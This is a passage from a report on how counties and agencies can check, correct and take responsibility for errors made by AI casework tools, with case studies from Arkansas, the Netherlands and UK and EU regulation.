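| Second readers | Good where the two readings are independent | Roughly doubles the reading |
| Random audits | Little, because they mainly measure errors | Cover few cases |

A citation lets a reviewer go straight to the source, and Nava's real chatbot gives the relevant policy text with its answers. The suggestions in the experiment had no citations, and Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether adding them improves accuracy. But citations may also reassure people who never read them. In a 2025 study by Yifan Ding and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, and trusted them less after checking the citations. A county should therefore count how often staff open the links.

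Confidence scores are easy to add, but they help only if they are accurate. About nine in ten of the statements that a tool marks as 90% certain should be true, and the county can test this on old cases. Gosciak and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that even accurate scores may not improve decisions when people and software make similar mistakes. If both Hanley and the agent misread a two-week pay slip as a weekly one, a score of 95% will only make her more certain of the wrong figure.

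Telling staff exactly where the tool fails is more useful than a general warning that "AI can make mistakes." Little evidence supports such warnings, and they can make people distrust correct answers as well. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which an AI tool improved people's accuracy only when they had an accurate idea of how it performed. If the county's own tests show that the transcription tool often misses corrections, such as Teresa's about Monday, Hanley knows to listen for them.

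Having reviewers **judge first**, before they see the AI's answer, has the best direct evidence for reducing over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI suggestions with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often, but people liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for a meal, so the effect may be larger or smaller in casework.

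Judging first also removes much of the time saving, because the person does the work before the software helps. It suits decisions that are quick but important, such as how urgent Caio's referral is. A supervisor could record "visit within 24 hours" after reading the teacher's report and only then see what the agent proposes. If the two differ, she has a reason to look again. Judging first would mean reading all of a 300-page file before seeing the agent's summary, so the county could do this only for a sample of files.

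**Planted errors** show how well reviewers catch mistakes. Airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A county could do the same by changing a sum of money, swapping two speakers or removing a request for help in some drafts. Wolfe's results suggest that making errors more common may itself help reviewers find them, but nobody seems to have tested this in casework.

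Managers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. In the earlier example of Hanley's office, the manager can see the 14 serious errors that caseworkers corrected in a month but not the six they missed. If caseworkers also catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, she can estimate that there were 14 divided by 0.7, or 20, serious errors in total. A random audit would take much longer to show this.

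The estimate works only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones, because reviewers catch obvious errors more often. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so she should combine several months of results. The software must refuse to file a note until it has removed any planted error the caseworker missed, and the county should first try this on invented families. Staff need to know that the tests happen and that nobody will use individual results to punish them, or they may spend their time looking for tricks.

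**Second readers** help most when they work separately. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. But if the second tends to overlook the same plausible sentences and finds only a fifth of the errors the first missed, together they catch 76%, for nearly twice the work. Britain's breast-screening programme has two people read each X-ray. In casework, a second reader is more likely to miss the same errors if she sees that a colleague has already signed the note.

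The worker's manager missed the problems in the ChatGPT-drafted court report in Victoria, but the department's lawyer, who read it for a different purpose, caught them. Counties should choose second readers who will look for different things than the first. For example, someone from the adult team would be quicker than another children's worker to question why a woman with dementia was looking after the breakfast. Because of the cost, few notes can have two readers, so counties should prioritize court papers and cases about to close. A second AI model can compare every draft with its transcript for much less money, but if staff then read only what it flags, they will miss the errors it misses.

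**Random audits** correct few errors because they cover few cases, but they show whether there is a problem, particularly a large one. Illingworth reports that the Home Office checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews and 45 (22%) failed. If the Home Office chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between roughly 17% and 28%. At that rate, even an audit of 20 summaries would almost certainly find at least one bad one, unlike the monthly audit in Hanley's office. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell whether a failed summary had a missing date or an invented conviction.

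Hanley's county could start by planting errors in drafts to see whether its reviewers need more help. It could then have reviewers judge the case before reading the AI's draft, and add a second reader, where a missed mistake would do the most harm. The county should decide in advance how to respond to poor results. For example, if staff catch fewer than 80% of serious planted errors over three months, managers would cut the number of drafts each person checks until the rate recovers. If the rate stays low even when staff have enough time, the county should stop using the tool for that task, because its staff can't reliably make the check the task depends on.

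## Assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes

Reviewers will miss some errors, so a county has to decide in advance who is responsible for an error and who corrects it. Suppose Hanley signs the draft record of her second visit without noticing the sentence "She admits to leaving the stove on". Odete had said this about herself. At the three-month review, the supervisor steps up the plan, partly because of that sentence, and Teresa hears of it for the first time.

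### One false sentence, five parties

A good log would show how the sentence got into Caio's record.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day of the visit, 11:05 | The transcription tool attributes the stove remark to Teresa, with 58% confidence |
| 11:06 | The language model writes the draft, which doesn't show the 58% |
| 16:10 | Hanley opens the draft |
| 16:12 | Hanley signs it without playing the recording |
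| Next day | Hanley copies the sentence into the assessment |
| Day 30 | The supplier deletes the recording |
| Day 80 | The supervisor reads the assessment and steps up the plan |

Suppose also that Hanley had eight other drafts to sign that afternoon, because her manager had raised caseloads when the tool arrived. The supplier's tests had shown that the tool often confuses relatives who talk together, but the supplier never told the county.

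| Party | What it owed | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley | An accurate note | Who had spoken, if she had stopped to think | Played ten seconds of the recording |
| Her manager | Enough time for checking | That staff signed drafts within minutes | Given Hanley fewer cases |
| The county | A tested tool and a way to correct mistakes | Nothing about confused voices, because it never tested for them | Tried the tool with three people in a kitchen |
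| The supplier | A warning about known faults | That the tool confuses relatives, and was unsure here | Shown the 58% beside the sentence |
| The model developer | Honest documentation of the model's limits | That a model can turn a remark into an admission, but nothing about Teresa | Very little about this sentence |

A workable rule is that each party is responsible for what it could have prevented with the knowledge, time and tools it had. By that rule, most of the responsibility here falls on the county, including Hanley's manager, and on the supplier. Hanley bears some too, because she was the only one of the five who had heard Odete speak.

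Each party's responsibility depends on the facts. If Hanley had had a free afternoon and a visible warning, she would be mostly responsible for the mistake. If the supplier had warned the county about relatives' voices and the county had ignored the warning, the supplier would be less responsible. A colleague who later relied on the signed note would bear almost no responsibility, because she had no reason to doubt it.

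The amount of work involved also matters. If 100 agencies each produce 400 notes a month, two extra minutes of listening per note adds up to more than 1,300 staff hours a month. The supplier could display its confidence figure to all of them with one software change.

Teresa shouldn't have to work out who caused the mistake. She can't investigate five organisations, and each could tell her to try another. The county chose the tool and holds the record, so it should answer to her for the whole mistake and then recover what it can from the supplier.

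### Why the caseworker usually answers for everything

The headline finding from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews is that social workers are currently fully accountable for what they do with AI tools, despite a lack of training and guidance (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026).

*The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises two studies that the regulator, Social Work England, commissioned in 2025. The studies found that it isn't always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's creators are responsible for what AI produces. Many respondents nevertheless thought social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their records. Of the 155 social workers surveyed, 24% had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Among social workers who had graduated in the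 past five years, 86% had received no specific preparation for AI in their training.

In their literature review, *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, Haider, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) describe responsibility for AI decisions as a legal concern. But 95% of the peer-reviewed articles they found came from health disciplines, so there is little research on how responsibility works in casework itself.

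Social Work England's professional standards, in force since 2019, require social workers to keep accurate records of how they reach decisions and to clarify who is accountable for work they delegate. The delegation requirement suits work given to a colleague or an assistant, who can accept a task and answer for it. Because software can't do this, responsibility tends to return to the person who signed off on the work.

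There are good reasons to hold the signatory responsible. Hanley will read more carefully if her registration or job depends on it. A court can also question her about the visit, which it can't do with a transcription tool. Making one person responsible also prevents everyone from blaming the computer and leaving the file uncorrected.

The objection is that workers shouldn't be held responsible for faults they had no way to detect. Hanley could have heard that the voice was Odete's, but she could not have discovered from one summary that a tool plays down women's needs. A triage worker who has only the summary and no time to open the file can't notice what is on page 41. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone," because the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controls, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

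Full responsibility can also make records less accurate. If admitting a mistake might end Hanley's career, she has a reason to correct the sentence without telling anyone. If she does, the supplier never hears about the fault, and other families keep suffering from it.

The objection shows that the caseworker isn't fully responsible, but she can still be responsible for some mistakes. Before disciplining anyone, an agency should ask whether she had the source, the time to consult it and the authority to change the draft. If she had all three, she should answer for a mistake she could have seen. Otherwise the agency should answer for it. Social Work England's summary supports part of this, since it gives employers the job of buying tools responsibly, training staff and checking the quality of what AI produces.

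### How suppliers pass the risk to agencies

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British law applies mainly once a system is in use, and that regulators can't test systems before release.

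The committee wants an AI Bill and a single regulator that can punish wrongdoing. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's 20 recommendations. Everyone in the supply chain would have to look for and prevent risks, according to their role and the seriousness of the harm. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and people significantly affected would have to receive a full, clear explanation of what the AI is for.

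The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared when campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), and it seems not to have appeared by early December.

In July the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement concluding that English law can generally deal with AI harms, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) reports. According to *AI liability clarified?*, professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee.

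The taskforce and the committee can both be right. A court may have clear rules for dividing a loss and still leave most of it with the council because the council agreed to that in its contract. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce notes that warranties, indemnities and exclusions typically determine whether losses pass up the chain. In an extreme American example, the agreement for the free part of the Riverside County pilot limited the supplier's liability for damages to zero.

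Teresa would be in a weak position against the supplier even in England. She has no contract with it, and without one, English law seldom lets people recover purely financial losses. Under data-protection law she could seek compensation from the council, but she could seek it from a supplier that merely processes data for the council only if the supplier had broken its own duties or ignored the council's instructions.

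A contract should therefore oblige the supplier to:

- disclose the faults it knows about, and new ones within days
- give notice before it changes the model, so that staff can repeat their tests
- hand over logs and help with investigations at no charge
- pay for the search and corrections when the fault was in its product.

A small charity may have no power to demand these terms. It could buy the tool through a larger authority, or use it only for tasks where a mistake would do clients little harm.

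### Arkansas: the hours nobody could explain

Two benefit systems show how long correction can take when no one accepts responsibility. Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how much home care disabled and older people on Medicaid received. After that, nurses filled in a questionnaire, and an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to put each person in a group with a fixed allowance. Nurses could not change a result they thought was wrong. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

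The cuts came to light because people phoned Legal Aid of Arkansas. Its lawyer Kevin De Liban found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, Axios reports. De Liban eventually worked it out. The litigation also revealed that the software company had left out a part of the algorithm that dealt with diabetes, and that a separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

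In 2016 a federal court found that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts to the people who had sued. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the system because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state tried to restore the system through an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. Arkansas introduced another method in 2019.

Correction therefore took more than two years, and the state ruling was based on a procedural defect. No court had to decide whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs. Responsibility was also badly divided. The researcher who designed the method had not written the faulty code, the software company had not chosen to cut anyone's care, and the nurse in Dobbs's home could neither explain nor reverse the decision. Only the state could have tested the whole system, for example by running it on the previous year's clients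 and visiting the people who would lose the most care.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years it reclaimed the entire allowance over small mistakes, such as a missing receipt for the parent's own contribution. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €500 might have to return all €10,000. Thousands of parents fell into debt, and many lost jobs, homes or marriages.

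Software was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, a self-learning model selected applications for closer checking, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications without learning why the model had selected them, according to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The tax office required full repayment because of how it interpreted the law, and the highest administrative court had upheld that interpretation.

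Some officials knew early that the tax office had acted wrongly. In 2014 it stopped the allowances of several hundred parents linked to one agency, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began to challenge the decision. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions until the government could no longer treat the cases as isolated.

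In October 2019 the administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts along with the tax office. The government resigned a month later. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data-protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality, and €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist.

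An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. Some were still waiting for full compensation more than ten years after the first disputes. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who had been placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. This doesn't prove that the debts caused the removals, but compensation can't undo any removals they did cause.

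Dutch parents used appeals, a court and an ombudsman, but appeals failed for years because the court applied the same harsh rule as the tax office. Appeals also didn't help parents who hadn't filed one. Robodebt similarly continued after people had shown that individual debts were wrong.

### What the EU AI Act will require

Under the EU's AI Act, software counts as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them. According to Recital 58, people who apply for such help typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

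The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what an organisation using a high-risk system must do. A benefits office must:

- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them
- suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk
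- report a serious incident immediately.

Public authorities must also register their use of the system and, before using it, assess its effect on fundamental rights. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

These duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind benefits offices. In 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, authorities already using a system by that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. An office could therefore delay compliance by more than two and a half years by launching early, which would be bad for its clients.

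Much casework software may also fall outside the category. According to the European Commission, a system does not decide eligibility if it uses anonymised data to suggest and pre-fill applications, or if it only chooses which official will assess a claim. A tool that drafts Hanley's notes would probably fall outside the category too, so the false sentence about the stove could change a family's life without triggering any of these duties.

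### British transparency records

UK transparency records, such as the one for the Disclosure and Barring Service's summaries, name the role of a senior responsible owner and describe any supplier's part. Central government departments must publish them for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with people. Councils, which run most social care, are only encouraged to publish them, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. It estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once staff have the information, so lack of time is a weak reason for not publishing one.

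A journalist or an advice charity can learn from a record that a tool exists, but Teresa can't learn from it that the tool affected her. The standard also gives an internal tool that sends diary invitations as an example of one that probably needs no record. An agent that schedules Hanley's visits might be exempt for the same reason, even though a missed visit can count against Teresa.

In England, Teresa's rights under data-protection law would be more useful. She could ask the council to correct inaccurate data, and it would normally have a month to answer. If it made the correction, it would also have to tell everyone who had received the data, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. A professional opinion is harder to correct, because the council can say that the record accurately shows what Hanley thought.

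### What due process protects in the United States

The Duartes' rights are strongest for SNAP. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that before a state ends someone's welfare benefits, it must give them notice with reasons and a hearing with an impartial official. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed weaker procedures for some other benefits. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including cost.

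An agency's error rate matters in court. In 2016, a federal judge found that the formula Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets was unreliable enough to violate due process.

SNAP rules give Teresa 90 days to request a hearing. If she asks before a cut takes effect, she can usually keep her old benefit until the decision, though she may have to repay it if she loses.

Her rights over Caio's record are weaker. Federal child-welfare funding requires states to let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, but the sentence about the stove isn't a finding. In *Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (2009), a federal appeals court sided with a California couple who remained on the state's child-abuse index after courts had found them innocent, holding that the lack of a fair way off the list violated due process. An ordinary note that influences a supervisor unnoticed is much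 harder to challenge.

A child has even less legal recourse when a mistake makes a home look safe. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect a child from a violent parent, even when caseworkers know about the danger. If software omits a disclosure from Caio's interview and somebody hurts him, due process probably won't help him, but state law might.

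### A procedure for putting mistakes right

The county can give Teresa more than the law requires.

1. Name an owner for each tool, and a deputy. The owner needs the power to switch it off. An organisation chart is not evidence of oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for a privacy professionals' association. Better evidence is a named reviewer, what she may decide, what makes her intervene, whom she alerts, and a record of what happened.

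2. Keep a log that can reconstruct each action. It should show who gave the task, which files the agent opened, the version of the model and its instructions, what it produced, what staff changed, who approved it and where it went. Six months is too short, because a family may first hear of a mistake at a later review or hearing. Once a month, someone should pick a sentence from a random file and try to trace it to its source. If she can't, the log is inadequate.

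3. Give notice with reasons. "Our system has updated your plan" tells Teresa nothing. The county could write, in Portuguese: "We will now visit every week because our notes say you left the stove on. Software drafted the notes and Ruth Hanley signed them. If this is wrong, call Ana Reyes. She can change the notes and the plan." The letter should go only to a safe address. Notice can wait if it would put a child in danger, but a manager should set a date for it.

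4. Let her appeal to a person who can change the result. That person should not have made the original decision, and should have the log, the source and Teresa's account. For a disputed note, ten working days is a reasonable limit. The recording may have gone by then, so a missing recording should not count against Teresa. If the county still disagrees with her, it should put her version beside the sentence, where every later reader will see both.

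5. Correct every copy, then reconsider every decision that relied on it. Changing "she admits" in the note doesn't reduce Teresa's weekly visits. The supervisor has to review the plan as if the sentence had never been there, and the county's lawyer has to tell the court if a judge has read it. Benefits offices should repay lost money without waiting for a claim.

6. Search for others affected. If the fault has existed for three months, an office producing 400 notes a month has 1,200 to consider. Suppose 30% involve three or more voices, which leaves 360. With a 30-day limit on recordings, staff can check only about 120 of those against the audio, which takes ten hours at five minutes each. For the other 240 they must ask the workers and families. The owner should therefore suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects a fault.

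7. Report the incident, including near misses. Hanley should be able to report a false sentence in two minutes, even if she signed it. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, which gives pilots some protection from penalties when they promptly report unintentional mistakes. Casework needs similar protection, except for deliberate falsification. The report should go to the owner and the supplier, and to other agencies that use the tool, without clients' details. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's rules on advanced AI, so for now agencies may have to arrange this themselves.

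8. Set the condition for switching the tool off before anyone starts using it. Some events should stop it at once, such as a false statement that contributes to a child's removal, data going to the wrong family, or a log that stops recording. For less serious errors, the county can use a count.

Suppose staff normally find one serious error a month, and the county stops the tool when the monthly count reaches a set limit. If errors occur independently, four or more will occur by chance in about 2% of months, or once in four years. If the true rate triples, the count has about a 35% chance of reaching four each month, so the county would typically take about three months to react. With a limit of three, it would typically react in under two months but have a false alarm about once a year. For children's records, the lower limit is worth the inconvenience. It works only if staff aren't penalized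 for finding more errors, since they could otherwise keep the tool running by checking less carefully.

A county must also be able to switch the tool off in practice. Staff need to remember how to write notes and manage a diary without it, so each team should work without it for a day every few months. A county that has already cut the posts it would need to work without the tool can't realistically switch it off.

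### Finding mistakes when the client can't complain

A procedure that starts with a complaint will miss Lia and parents who are afraid of the county, and it may miss Odete. A low number of complaints doesn't show that mistakes are rare, because the people who suffer them may be unable to object.

Suppose an agency cuts 1,000 people's care hours, 50 of them appeal, and 25 win. If half of the other 950 cuts were also wrong, another 475 people wrongly lost hours. The real number may be much lower, since people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, or higher, if the most disabled people couldn't appeal. The agency can estimate it by re-examining a random 100 of the 950 cases, and should do so before announcing that 97.5% of its decisions stood.

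To check a note about a child, the county can ask people who already know the child. A teacher can confirm whether the note matches what she reported. In England, an independent reviewing officer oversees the plan of each child in care. In US court cases about abuse or neglect, the child has a guardian ad litem, who is appointed to represent the child's interests. The officer and the guardian should both know which documents AI drafted and be able to ask for the source. Many families never have a child in care or a court case, so the county's monthly review of notes with a few clients should include some of these families.

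An advocate or a day-centre worker may notice that Odete's plan describes someone else's habits. Relatives can help too, but the county shouldn't rely on a relative who controls her money or might be hurting her.

Other records can reveal mistakes without anyone's help. School registers can contradict a note that Caio missed Monday, and pay slips can contradict an income figure. Each check should use only the records needed for the fact in question, or looking for mistakes will become another reason to collect everything about the family. A mismatch should lead only to a question, as with benefit claims.

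The county should also check on people who stop appearing in its figures. If Portuguese-speaking families abandon applications twice as often after the county starts using an agent, or adults with dementia stop receiving visits, the owner should phone or visit some of them. They may not have complained because the county's last message was in English or went to a number they no longer use.
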